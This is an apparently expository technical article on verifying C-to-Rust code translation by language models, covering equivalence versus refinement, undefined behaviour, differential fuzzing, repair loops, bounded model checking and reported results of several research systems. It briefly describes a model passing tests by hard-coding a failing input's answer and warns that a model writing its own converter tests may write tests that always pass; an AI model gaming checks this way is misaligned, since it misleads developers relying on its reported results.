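# Verified code translation and rewriting with language models: what has been demonstrated and where the guarantees stop

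## What does it mean for a translated program to be correct?

Code translation turns a program in one programming language (the *source*) into a program in another (the *target*) that should do the same job. A growing body of research covers translating C into Rust, and most of the newer translators use a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, to write the new program. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, counted 34 such translators made public by the end of October 2026. Each comes with a success rate, measured by an automatic procedure (the *check*) that accepts or rejects translations.

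### Why C, and why Rust

A C program can compute almost any memory address and write to it. The language does not stop a program from writing past the end of an array (a buffer overflow) or using memory after releasing it (a use after free), and attackers use both mistakes to run their own code. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program accesses only memory belonging to the object it is working on, and only while that object exists. Wallach, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, says in the talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory-safety flaws in C or C++.

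Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects programs that break its rules. The compiler cannot check some things in advance, such as whether an index falls inside an array, so the running program checks them and stops with an error, called a panic, if a check fails. Rust has no garbage collector, so it runs about as fast as C. Inside blocks marked `unsafe`, the programmer is responsible for memory safety, and the compiler no longer guarantees it.

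Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old C by hand would cost $1 trillion. DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the job and match the quality of a skilled Rust developer's work.

The older approach to automation uses fixed rules. The best-known rule-based translator is C2Rust, which the companies Immunant and Galois have developed for more than a decade. It parses the C and translates each construct into equivalent Rust. Its primary goal, according to the documentation of Immunant's *C2Rust*, is to preserve functionality, so a project's test suite should still pass after translation. The output still closely resembles C. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) show C2Rust's translation of a three-line hello-world program, which is eleven lines long and calls C's own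 `printf` from unsafe code. Nitin, Lemos do Valle and colleagues (2025) describe C2Rust's output as "almost always correct", but nobody has proved the translator correct, and its output keeps most of the dangers of the original. Galois' *C2Rust* page describes the tool as a first step, after which experts finish the migration by hand, as Immunant did for the video decoder dav1d.

Language models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can replace C's pointers and loops with the constructs a Rust programmer would choose, but they can also translate the program incorrectly. *C2RustXW* (2026) ran both approaches on the same small programs. On 200 programs from CodeNet, C2Rust produced 193 translations whose output matched the C program's, and a translator relying purely on a language model produced 71. On 90 programs from GitHub, the figures were 85 and 62. In the GitHub translations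 that compiled, 99.8% of C2Rust's lines were unsafe, compared with 2.8% of the language model's. The model was DeepSeek-V3, which is old, so its match rates understate what current models do. C2Rust's unsafe lines come from its method, so a newer model would not change them.

### Tests, oracles and a function that adds

The simplest way to check whether a translation is correct is to run it. A *test* is an input together with the output it should produce, and the *oracle* is whatever supplies that expected output. Translation is unusual in that the source program can serve as the oracle, so a tester can run both programs on the same input and compare their outputs. Someone still has to decide what counts as output. Okhravi and colleagues compare the text a program prints, its error messages and its return code, and, for libraries, the state they leave behind. They call this "an empirical,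 test-based notion of correctness, not a formal one".

Formally, a translation is correct if it is *equivalent* to the source, meaning that the two programs behave identically on every input. The two can differ widely even when the program is very small. For example, a C function might add the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 using unsigned 32-bit integers.

```c
uint32_t sum(uint32_t n) {
    uint32_t s = 0;
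    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s += i;
    return s;
}
```

A translator aiming for tidy Rust might replace the loop with the schoolbook formula n(n − 1)/2.

```rust
fn sum(n: u32) -> u32 {
    n.wrapping_mul(n.wrapping_sub(1)) / 2
}
```

Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps around, starting again from zero at 2³² (4,294,967,296), so the C function has one definite answer for every n. The Rust operations `wrapping_mul` and `wrapping_sub` wrap in the same way. The two functions agree for every n from 5, where both return 10, to 65,536, where both return 2,147,450,880. But at n = 65,537, the C function returns 2,147,516,416 and the Rust function returns 32,768.

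The answers differ because the Rust multiplies before it halves. The product 65,537 × 65,536 is 4,295,032,832, which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so it wraps to 65,536, and half of that is 32,768. The C loop never computes this product, and its sum fits in 32 bits. In binary, the Rust loses the 33rd bit of the product, which halving would have moved into the 32nd place, so whenever the two answers differ, they differ by exactly 2³¹. This happens for 2,147,483,647 values of n, one short of half the possible inputs, but a test suite of everyday numbers would never find one.

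Replacing the loop was a sound idea. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) found that Clang, one of the main C compilers, automatically does the same to a loop of this kind. Clang multiplies in 64-bit registers and halves the product before truncating it to 32 bits, which preserves the bit that a 32-bit multiplication would lose.

An equivalent translation matches the source program, including its mistakes. A translation can also be judged against a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do, written separately from its code. If the specification here were "return the sum of the whole numbers below n", the C function would be wrong from n = 92,683, where the true sum no longer fits in 32 bits and the function returns 55,607. An equivalent translation would still have to return 55,607. Hassnain also judged translations by equivalence when re-testing released ones,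 and counted as a defect one case where the Rust was correct and the C had the bug. Most old code has no specification. Wallach writes that if the code is the spec, it is unclear what "equivalent" should mean, and that legacy projects often lack good test suites too.

### When the source has no right answer

Suppose that every variable in the C function is instead a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, and that callers only pass n of 0 or more. The sum fits under that limit for n = 65,536 but overflows for n = 65,537. Signed overflow in C is *undefined behaviour*, an operation for which the language standard permits any result, including a wrapped number or a crash. Compilers use this freedom to optimise code as if overflow never happens.

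Here is the matching Rust, with the same unsigned arithmetic inside.

```rust
fn sum(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let m = n as u32;
    (m.wrapping_mul(m.wrapping_sub(1)) / 2) as i32
}
```

For n up to 65,536, the Rust returns what the C returns. From 65,537 on, the C is undefined, so any answer from the Rust is correct. The same arithmetic that was a faulty translation of the unsigned function is therefore a correct translation of the signed one. This depends on the assumption about callers, because for n = −1 the C loop never starts and the function returns 0, while the Rust returns 1.

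This relation is *refinement* rather than equivalence, because the two programs may behave differently above the limit. Let Beh(S) be the set of behaviours the source may show and Beh(T) the set the target may show. The target refines the source when Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S), that is, when everything the target can do is something the source was allowed to do. On an input where the source is undefined, Beh(S) contains every behaviour, so the condition always holds. *CrossTL* (2025), a paper on translating programs for graphics processors, allows a refinement to settle choices that the source left open and to give a meaning to undefined operations, but not to produce a result that the source ruled out or to make a defined operation undefined.

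Besides undefined behaviour, the C standard leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call. If two arguments each print something different, the C program has two permitted outputs, while the Rust translation, which evaluates them from left to right, has one. The Rust therefore refines the C but is not equivalent to it. Refinement and equivalence coincide when the source has exactly one behaviour for every input, as the unsigned sum does. A refinement in one direction may not hold in reverse. Translating the signed example from Rust back into C would not be a refinement, because the C would be undefined on inputs where the Rust has an answer.

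Refinement can accept translations that nobody would want, as an example from Wallach's talk shows. A short C program copies its first argument into an eight-byte buffer, compares it with the password "s3cr8tpw", and prints "Welcome!" if they match. Wallach uses it to show that a long argument can run past the buffer and overwrite the variable that records success. But even the right password overflows the buffer, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to the end of every string. The program's behavior is therefore undefined on every input that could make it print "Welcome!", so under refinement a Rust program that does nothing is a correct translation. The Rust that Google's Gemini wrote, which Wallach calls perfect, strictly fails the same definition, because Rust's `args()` panics on an argument that is not valid Unicode, while the C program exits quietly if that argument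 is short.

Researchers have handled undefined behaviour in C in different ways. *&inator* (2026), a tool that works out Rust types for C interfaces, guarantees correct results only for C without undefined behaviour (with some stated exceptions). For other C programs, its developers expect the translation to follow the intended behaviour and probably panic where the C would read past the end of a buffer. Okhravi and colleagues use the compiled program as the reference. They write that "C means what LLVM does", where LLVM is the compiler toolkit that both Clang and the Rust compiler use. If the compiled C reliably gives some output, they expect the Rust to give the same output, even if the C has undefined behaviour.

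The same translation can be correct under one of these policies and incorrect under another. Working through the instructions that Godbolt prints for the signed sum gives −2,147,450,880 at n = 65,537. The Rust gives 32,768, which is correct by the C standard and incorrect by the benchmark's definition. This conflict does not currently affect the benchmark's scores, because its automated scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour. Hassnain follows the standard and counts a difference only on inputs where the C appears to be well defined. That seems the better rule for judging a translator, since a compiler upgrade could change what the compiled C does on the other inputs. But for a team replacing a working system, what the old binary did may matter more.

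### Why some pairs resist proof and others do not

It would be convenient to have a program that takes any source and any target and answers whether they are equivalent. No such program can exist. Suppose one did. Take an arbitrary program P and build two others: one prints 0, and the other runs P silently and then prints 0. The two are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes. The equivalence checker would therefore decide, for any program, whether it ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem of 1951 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. (A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could list all its states. The number is far too large for that to help.)

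The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pair of programs, but a particular pair may still be provable. The unsigned sum shows how a proof can cover four billion inputs without running any of them. The proof uses the claim that whenever the loop is about to add i, the running total s equals i(i − 1)/2 modulo 2³². At the start i and s are both 0, so the claim holds. Adding i turns i(i − 1)/2 into i(i + 1)/2, which is the same formula for the next i, so each step preserves the claim. The loop stops when i reaches n, so for every n the C function returns n(n − 1)/2 modulo 2³². The next step is to show that the Rust expression gives the same result, but this fails once n(n − 1) reaches 2³². For the signed function, that point lies beyond the last defined input, so the proof succeeds.

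A tool built on such reasoning can return a proof, an input on which the programs differ, or no answer. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) reports results for 519 translated programs: 486 were proved correct, 26 had an input on which the programs differed, and 7 got no answer. Manual inspection showed that only 3 of the 26 were real translation errors. The other 23 came from undefined behaviour in the C, mostly signed overflow, that Clang had compiled into code with definite behaviour.

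*Translation validation* means proving each individual translation correct, instead of proving the translator correct once. Either approach is possible in theory for a rule-based translator, but a language model follows no procedure that anyone could verify in advance, so only validation is available. Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out that the validator may itself be faulty. If the validator is proved correct, however, using it with an untrusted translator gives guarantees as strong as those of a verified translator.

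### From compiling to proof

Few translators come with proofs, and most success rates are based on weaker checks. The table orders the usual checks by how strong a claim a pass supports, and applies each to the faulty unsigned sum. *Differential fuzzing* runs the source and target on many generated inputs and compares their outputs. *Bounded model checking* searches all behaviours up to a fixed number of loop steps or a fixed input size.

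| Check | What a pass establishes | The unsigned sum |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles | The types fit, and code outside `unsafe` blocks has Rust's memory-safety guarantees | Passes |
| It passes tests | Right answers on the listed inputs | Passes if no listed n exceeds 65,536 |
| It survives fuzzing | No difference on any generated input | Depends on the range of the generator |
| It holds up to a bound | No difference on any input within the bound | Passes at any bound up to 65,536 |
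| It has a proof | No wrong answer on any permitted input | Fails, at n = 65,537 |

The table ranks checks by what they claim to establish, but a check higher in the table can still catch a bug that a lower one misses. A fuzzer that draws n uniformly from all 32-bit values would get a wrong answer on about half its tries. One that stays between 0 and 512, the range Hassnain used for one group of integer functions, would never find the bug. Bounded checking covers every case within its limit, but the limits are often small. When Kim and colleagues ran an existing bounded checker for comparison, they let it follow each loop for at most 14 iterations. That is too few to find this bug, because the two sums first differ when the C loop runs 65,537 times.

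## How do language models translate code and check it by running it?

Almost every published translator generates a candidate program, runs it alongside the source, and tries again if their results differ. In 2024, systems did this mostly for fragments of about a hundred lines. Arvinte and Cornelius of Intel (*IDEAS for TRACTOR*, 2026) translated 112,000 lines of C piece by piece, but for that project they checked only that the Rust compiled, because they wanted to find out how much work a developer would need to do to repair it.

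### The pipeline

A parser first splits the program into units, each a single function, type definition, macro or global variable. Early models needed this step. In the user study *Translating C To Rust* (2024), researchers gave whole programs to two of the leading systems of the day and got Rust that did not compile. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues suggest why length matters in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024). If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) wrong with probability e, it gets n tokens right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats errors as independent and every error as fatal. Newer models make far fewer errors, but small units still make faults easier to locate.

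The translator then sorts the units so that each comes after everything it depends on. If `main` calls `parse`, and `parse` uses a type `Token`, the order is `Token`, `parse`, `main`. Units that depend on each other in a circle can't be sorted this way, so the model has to translate them together. Intel's system, IDEAS, encountered a circle of 133 units in libgit2, a library implementation of the version-control program Git.

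This order translates data types first, and a bad choice of type affects every function that depends on it. In *Syzygy*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024) give the example of an array inside a C structure, which Rust could store as a fixed-size array or a growable vector. Their system could not change a type later, so they wrote the Rust structures by hand. IDEAS has the model write conversions between the C and Rust versions of each type, and tests them before translating any function that uses the type.

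For each unit, the prompt contains the C code and the Rust already written for its dependencies. It often contains facts about pointers too. A C pointer of type `int *` may point to one integer or to an array, may be null, and may share memory with another argument. Rust has different types for these cases. Syzygy runs the C program and records which cases occur, while other systems infer them from the code.

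Next, the translator compiles the result and returns any errors to the model. Rust's error messages are detailed, and models can usually act on them. When IDEAS translated libgit2, no unit failed to compile more than four times in a row. But Rust that compiles can still be badly wrong. When Shetty and colleagues left out all testing, they produced a version of the compression library Zopfli for under $100 that compiled but crashed on the input "Hello, World". The translated libgit2 compiled too, but its `git blame` command crashed immediately. One cause was a line that compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents.

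The translator therefore also runs source and target on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, it asks the model either to revise the translation, usually showing it the failing input and both outputs, or to write a new one. This cycle of checking and revising is called the *repair loop*, and it ends when the unit passes or the attempts run out. Once all units pass, the translator joins them into one program and tests it.

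### Passing one value to two languages

A C function and its Rust translation usually cannot take the same value. C passes a string as the address of its first byte, for example, while Rust passes the length as well. A test therefore needs an adapter, A, that turns a source value into the matching target value. For a source function f, a target function g and an input x, the test checks that

A(f(x)) = g(A(x)).

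In most systems, a language model also writes the adapter, and a bad adapter can make a correct translation fail or hide an error. For example, if the Rust type lacks a field that the C type has, the adapter drops that field from the C result, and the comparison can't detect that the Rust code never computed it. A round-trip test catches this by converting a C value to Rust and back and checking that the result matches the original. However, an adapter that swaps two fields when converting to Rust and swaps them back when converting to C would still pass. Arvinte and Cornelius also warn that a model writing both the converters and their tests may write tests that always pass.

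**End-to-end tests** run a complete program and compare its output with the expected output. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes SACTOR, a system that can run these tests on a partly translated program. SACTOR compiles a Rust function as a library, links it into the C program in place of the original function, and runs the project's tests on the combined program. The C code calls the Rust function through a *foreign-function interface*, which lets code in one language call code in another.

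SACTOR translates the C code into Rust twice. The first version keeps C's types and unsafe pointers, so it links easily. The second is idiomatic Rust without unsafe code, and needs a wrapper that converts the C arguments, calls the function and converts the result back. On a small URL parser, SACTOR produced verified idiomatic versions of only 10 of 23 functions, mainly because the model could not write correct wrappers. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from C2Rust's unsafe output. A model rewrites that output one slice at a time, and the system runs the end-to-end tests after each slice.

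End-to-end tests are useful because functions receive inputs the real program produces, but the tests check only the program's output. They can miss a wrong intermediate value that doesn't affect the output on a particular run, and they don't check code they never execute.

**Unit tests** call one function directly, so they detect wrong intermediate values too. Valid inputs can be hard to find, since a function may require, say, two arrays of equal length. Syzygy gets them by running the whole C program and recording each function's arguments when the call begins, then its arguments and result when the call ends. It records the arguments again because C functions often return results by changing them. A model then converts these records into Rust tests. The 26 top-level inputs that Shetty and colleagues used for Zopfli executed 88% of its lines.

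A model can also write the tests from scratch. Arvinte and Cornelius gave 68 C libraries, one at a time, to an *agent* (a model that can edit files and run commands) and asked it to write tests covering every branch. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the agent's tests covered 88% of branches on average. These tests worked as well as expert-written ones when used as feedback during translation.

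Types from external libraries are harder to test because a library may hide their fields. For example, a program cannot copy an encryption key field by field if only the library's own functions can read or build one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translate Go into Rust in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*. Their model writes adapters that use only a library's public functions, such as one that exports a key in a standard byte format. The test inputs come from the Go project's unit tests. The system also looks up existing Rust equivalents for the library functions, because models tend to invent them. On six small projects, it translated an average of 95.83% of functions into Rust that compiled and gave the same results as the Go code on those inputs. Without the lookup, no function that used an external library compiled.

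**Differential fuzzing** generates many inputs automatically. Eniser and colleagues' system, usually known as FLOURINE but spelled Fluorine in their paper, generates a complete starting state in Rust and runs the translation on it. It also writes the state out as JSON, a text format most languages can read, and loads it into the C or Go original. It then converts the original's end state back to Rust and compares it with the translation's. Comparing whole states matters for a function such as `add` in one of their Go libraries, which returns nothing and only changes its arguments.

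Some data types cannot be converted to JSON. In 52.6% of FLOURINE's failed translations, the fuzzer could not convert the data types, so it could not check whether the translation was correct. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the text format by generating a C program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments and calls both functions directly, the Rust one through the foreign-function interface. A crash counts as a difference only if the Rust function crashes and the C function does not.

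Both fuzzers accept a translation if they find no difference within the time limit, which is five minutes for FLOURINE. They can try far more inputs than any project's tests contain, but they may generate inputs that no caller would pass.

### What the systems reported

The 2024 results are mostly of historical interest because they came from models that are now several generations old. Each system's developers reported the figures below, except where Zhou and colleagues ran C2SaferRust to compare it with SACTOR.

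| System | What it translated | Check during translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOURINE (2024) | 408 samples from seven C and Go projects | Fuzzing for five minutes | 47.3% accepted with GPT-4o, the best of five models |
| Syzygy (2024) | Zopfli, about 3,000 lines | Unit tests recorded from 26 inputs | Passed a million further inputs after one more repair |
| C2SaferRust (2025) | Two sets of 100 small C programs | End-to-end tests after each slice | 90% and 93% accepted |
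| SACTOR (2025) | The same two sets | End-to-end tests on a C and Rust hybrid | At best 93% and 84% accepted |

All of SACTOR's accepted programs were free of unsafe code, while about three quarters of C2SaferRust's output on the second set was still unsafe, so SACTOR's lower figure on that set does not make it the worse translator. Syzygy's million-input comparison checked only whether the C and Rust versions achieved the same compression ratio, so compressed data of the right length but with the wrong contents would have passed.

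The percentage of tests passed is easy to confuse with the percentage of programs that pass all their tests, but a program that fails even one test still has a bug. Arvinte and Cornelius report both percentages for 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Translating without test feedback, GPT-5.4 passed 87.8% of the tests but passed every test for only 63 projects, or 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 99% of the tests and passed every test for 73 projects, or 91%.

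### What repair adds

With feedback from the tests, GPT-5.4 completed 70 of the 80 projects, up from 63 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75, up from 73.

Weiss and colleagues studied the effect in more detail on 50 C files, 30 of them from car software that is not public. They ran their system 20 times on each file with GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that at least one of five runs would succeed. The chance was 69% with a single call to the model per run, 78% with one round of repair allowed, and 79% with up to four. Newer reasoning models started higher, but most of their gain also came in the first round.

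Much of that gain probably came from fixing compiler errors. In the same experiment, the first repair raised the chance of getting Rust that compiled from 88% to 98%. Eniser and colleagues fixed compiler errors first, then compared four ways of responding when the fuzzer found a difference. Starting the translation again worked better than showing the model the failing inputs. They attribute this to the fuzzer's inputs being large and random, which gave the model little idea of what was wrong. IDEAS also starts a unit again from scratch when it fails a test. Eniser and colleagues used random inputs and models from 2024, so a current model might still learn more from a short, well-chosen example.

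Results also vary from run to run. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the C in 51 ways that should not change its behaviour, such as renaming variables, adding dead code or swapping `for` loops for `while` loops. Most of these rewrites barely changed the average success rate. The clearest exception was having a model split the code into more functions, which made translation harder. But one version of a file sometimes succeeded where another failed, so trying several and keeping whichever passed raised the success rate by up to 9%. File size mattered more than style, with files under 500 tokens almost always succeeding and files over 1,000 mostly failing.

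### Why passing the tests in the loop is weak evidence

Keeping whichever version passes is a good strategy if the check is reliable. If it isn't, the strategy also selects for wrong translations that happen to pass.

Suppose a test shows that the faulty `sum` from the previous section returns the wrong answer at n = 65,537. The model could repair it properly by doing the multiplication in 64 bits, or it could add a line that returns 2,147,516,416 whenever n is 65,537. Either version would pass every test in the loop. The difference can show up on a *held-out input*, which is one the loop never used. At n = 70,000, for example, the correct answer is 2,449,965,000, but the patched version returns 302,481,352. Special cases this crude are easy to spot in a review, but a repair can be too narrow in less obvious ways.

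Retrying causes a similar problem even if the model never sees a test. For example, each attempt at an easy program might have a 60% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, while for a hard program both chances are 2%. About 6% of the accepted translations would be wrong with one attempt at each program, rising to about 20% with up to twenty attempts at each. The share rises because the extra attempts mostly add translations of the hard program, half of which are wrong.

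Syzygy's translation of Zopfli passed all the tests recorded from the 26 inputs but crashed on some of the million held-out inputs. One function passed along a whole list where the C code used only the first part of it. Shetty and colleagues gave the failure back to the model, which fixed it with a small change, and the translation then passed the entire suite. The million inputs were no longer held out by then, because the repair had relied on a failure they exposed.

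A newer approach translates from a description of the program instead of from its code. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had a model describe in ordinary English what each of 300 short C programs does, but not how. They hoped that translating from these descriptions would produce more natural Rust, and the translations did contain about a sixth as many unsafe blocks as translations from the code. But they were less accurate. With GPT-5.2, translations from the code passed 98.6% of the tests, while translations from unchecked descriptions passed as few as 86%.

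To improve the descriptions, the researchers had the model write a new C program from each one, ran the program on the tests, and revised the description if the program failed. This raised the pass rate to 95.3%, and giving the translator both the code and the checked description raised it to 98.3%. However, the same tests guided the revisions and produced the final scores, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new inputs. The model revising a description saw only a written diagnosis, not the tests, which makes copying answers harder.

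### A second agent that looks for differences

*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ACToR, a system that adds harder tests as the translation improves. One agent first translates the C program into safe Rust to pass 15 tests. A second agent then reads both programs, builds a fuzzer suited to their input format, and picks three inputs on which the outputs differ. ACToR permanently adds these inputs to the test set, and the first agent repairs the translation. The cycle runs ten times.

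The evaluation used six Unix utilities averaging 424 lines, with at least 60 held-out tests per program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.2% of the tests without the second agent and 98.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, passed 94.7% without the loop. Three repeat runs of the full system averaged 97.0%, so its lead over Opus may be smaller than the 3.5 points in the main results.

The improvement depends on which tests are used, not just how many. Li and colleagues replaced the second agent with one that wrote tests to execute as many lines of the C as possible, and let it run longer so that both versions cost about the same. The resulting translations failed 102 of the 177 tests that ACToR had collected, while ACToR's translations failed 22 of the other agent's 447. ACToR looks for tests that an earlier translation failed, so its tests are unusually hard, and users would not see a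 failure rate of 102 out of 177. But the other agent executed more lines of the C than ACToR, so high coverage does not guarantee that a test suite will find the errors.

Held-out tests also reveal errors that other translators miss. C2SaferRust ran end-to-end tests after translating each slice of a program, but its translations of seven programs from its own benchmark passed 76.3% of a held-out test suite. After ACToR revised those translations, they passed 92.9%.

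ACToR misses errors too. Li and colleagues also ran a version without the fuzzer and tried each version's translations on the other's tests. The full system's translations passed 73% of the reduced version's tests, and the reduced version's passed 71% of the full system's, though both passed nearly all of their own. Each version had missed many errors that the other found. The two scores are close, so most of ACToR's advantage seems to come from an agent reading the code and looking for errors, with the fuzzer adding little.

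### What each check would make of the faulty sum

The unsigned `sum` would pass end-to-end tests unless one of them led to a call with a large enough n. Even then, the tests might miss the error. The two answers differ by exactly 2³¹, so if the program used the sum only to choose one of 1,024 slots in a table, it would choose the same slot either way. Unit tests recorded from those runs would check the return value directly, but only for the values of n that occurred. An agent asked to cover every line could stop after testing n = 10, because that executes every line of both functions.

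A fuzzer that draws n from the full 32-bit range should find the bug quickly, although long loops slow it down. If the C loop runs a billion times a second, an average draw takes about two seconds, so the fuzzer can test about 140 values in five minutes, far more than it needs. With a limit of a hundredth of a second per value, it could try 30,000 values in the same time and finish about 70 of them. Compiling with optimisation may remove the delay entirely, because Clang replaces the loop with a formula.

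Slower code could hide the bug completely. If the C computed the same sum by repeatedly adding 1 in an inner loop, reaching the first wrong answer, at n = 65,537, would take 2,147,516,416 additions, or just over two seconds. With a limit of one second per input, every input on which the programs differ would time out, and a fuzzer that ignored timeouts would accept the faulty translation.

ACToR's second agent might well notice from the Rust that the multiplication can overflow, and test a large n. On the signed version, that test could lead it to reject a correct translation, because the C allows any answer from n = 65,537 on. ACToR tries to screen out unreliable tests by compiling the C in two ways, for example at two optimisation levels, and requiring the same output from both. But here an unoptimised build would typically wrap around to −2,147,450,880, and Clang's optimised code gives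 the same number. The test would pass the screen, and the first agent would have to change correct Rust.

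## What do bounded and symbolic checks establish?

Symbolic checks treat a program's input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and reason about many values at once. They can find an error that occurs on one input in four billion, which a fuzzer would almost certainly miss. If a check covers every way the program can run, a pass is a proof. Loops usually prevent full coverage, so most checks stop at some limit, and a pass establishes nothing about inputs beyond it.

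### What the solver has to answer

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on variables instead of values and collects the conditions on each path. Suppose a C function returns x − 100 if x is greater than 100, and otherwise returns x. Its two paths have the conditions x > 100 and x ≤ 100, with the results x − 100 and x respectively, and together they cover every input.

To compare the function with a translation, a checker builds a formula that holds only for inputs on which the two results differ. It passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. Any values the solver finds that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the functions agree on every input. The solver may also run out of time before reaching either result. Suppose the translator wrote `>=` instead of `>`. At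 x = 100, the C returns 100 and the Rust returns 0. A solver finds this input at once, while a fuzzer drawing from all 32-bit values has one chance in four billion of finding it on each try.

Loops are harder. The unsigned `sum` from the first section tests i < n before every iteration, so each number of iterations is a separate path that covers a single n. Following these paths one by one has no advantage over testing n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

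*Bounded model checking* puts all paths up to a limit into one formula, by replacing the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. With three copies, the C function becomes:

```
s0 = 0
s1 = if 0 < n then s0 + 0 else s0
s2 = if 1 < n then s1 + 1 else s1
s3 = if 2 < n then s2 + 2 else s2
```

The checker then uses the solver to search for an n of at most 3 for which s3 differs from n(n − 1)/2, calculated in the same wrapping 32-bit arithmetic as the Rust code. It must exclude larger values because they would need a fourth copy. No such n exists, so the check passes.

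With 100 copies, the solver checks the same question for n up to 100. The product n(n − 1) is then at most 9,900, far below the 2³² at which it wraps. The solver correctly finds no n in that range that gives different results, so the wrong translation passes. The check covers 101 of 4,294,967,296 inputs. Finding the bug takes at least 65,537 copies, and covering every input takes 4,294,967,295.

Model checkers can use an *unwinding check* to detect whether any input needs more iterations than the limit allows. Here n = 101 does, so the check fails. If users turn the check off, the result covers only executions within the limit.

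The result also depends on how the checker represents the program. Clang's optimiser replaces the C loop with a formula, so a checker that works on the optimised code has no loop to unroll, and the solver should quickly find an n for which the two functions differ. But if a checker represents 32-bit integers as whole numbers that never wrap, both functions return the true sum, and no unrolling limit would expose the bug.

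### An oracle in the target language

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) translates the source program into Rust twice so that it can compare two versions in the same language. For the first version, a standard compiler turns the C, C++ or Go program into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that many languages compile to, and an existing tool, rWasm, rewrites the WebAssembly as Rust. The result reads like assembly language and is hard to maintain, but VERT uses it as the oracle because both steps follow fixed rules. A language model separately writes a readable Rust version, and VERT generates code that gives both versions the same input and compares their outputs.

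VERT then checks the readable version in three stages, each limited to 120 seconds. The first tests it on random inputs. The second runs Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, with unwinding checks off. The third turns those checks on and raises the loop limit until Kani has covered every iteration or time runs out. When a stage finds a counterexample, VERT can add it to the prompt for the next attempt, up to 20 attempts in all.

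The table adds up the published counts for Anthropic's Claude 2 across the three source languages. The counts cover 1,430 programs, nearly all solutions to programming-contest problems.

| Programs that passed | One attempt | Retries and compiler repairs | Retries with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 605 | 1,154 | 1,195 |
| Random testing | 130 | 644 | 699 |
| Bounded check | 15 | 109 | 585 |
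| Full check | 0 | 10 | 43 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures. It reports that, across 1,394 programs, VERT raised the share passing random tests from 31% to 54% and the share passing the bounded check from 1% to 42%. The counts in the table match the abstract on the bounded check but give 9% and 49% for random tests.

Claude 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would produce far more correct translations. The drop from 585 to 43 comes mostly from a limit of the checker. Yang and colleagues found loops over the input in 86% of the programs that Kani failed to verify. Even in the full check, VERT only generates arrays up to the length that appears in a sample call, so it misses any error that needs a longer array.

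Counterexamples raised the number of programs passing the bounded check more than fivefold, but barely changed the number passing random tests. Many translations seem to have had errors that random inputs did not reveal but that the model could fix once it saw a failing input. The narrow repairs described in the previous section are also less of a risk here. If the model adds a special case for one failing input, the solver can return another, so the repair has to work for every input within the limit.

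### One function at a time

VERT's programs are short and mostly self-contained. In a larger project, functions call each other, and some of the translated ones may not compile. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) therefore checks each function separately. It compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM's intermediate language and runs both in KLEE, a symbolic executor. It makes the arguments symbolic, following pointers up to ten levels deep, and replaces calls to other functions with *stubs*, which skip the real code and return a new unknown value.

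A match therefore shows at most that a function is correct if the functions it calls are correct. Stubs can also hide errors in the caller. If a stub returns an unknown value regardless of its arguments, a translation that passes the wrong argument can still match, unless the checker also compares the arguments.

RustAssure represents each symbolic result as a graph of operations and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, with zero edits counting as a match. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to build than one that uses a solver to check whether the results can differ. However, two expressions can have different graphs and always give the same value. RustAssure removes some harmless differences, such as the steps Rust adds to detect overflow, but it could not match a rewritten algorithm to the original. On each path through the C `sum`, the result is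 a plain number, while the Rust result is an expression in n. The graph of a correct Rust version that multiplied in 64 bits would differ from the C graph as much as the faulty version's does.

The method finds errors that tests miss. The library u8c has a function that decodes one UTF-8 character. Given the invalid byte sequence C2 41, the original C function returns an error code and stores the first byte, C2, in an output argument. A language model's translation returned the same error code but stored 02, a half-decoded value. For invalid text, the library's tests check only the error code, so the translation would pass them.

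GPT-4o translated 176 functions from five C projects into Rust. The Rust compiled for 158 of them, and 72% of those matched the C. RustAssure found 37 buggy functions across four models. It also found 11 bugs that the fuzzer FLOURINE missed. Bai and Palit report the accuracy of its alarms for two libraries, where it missed none of the known errors and about one alarm in eight was false.

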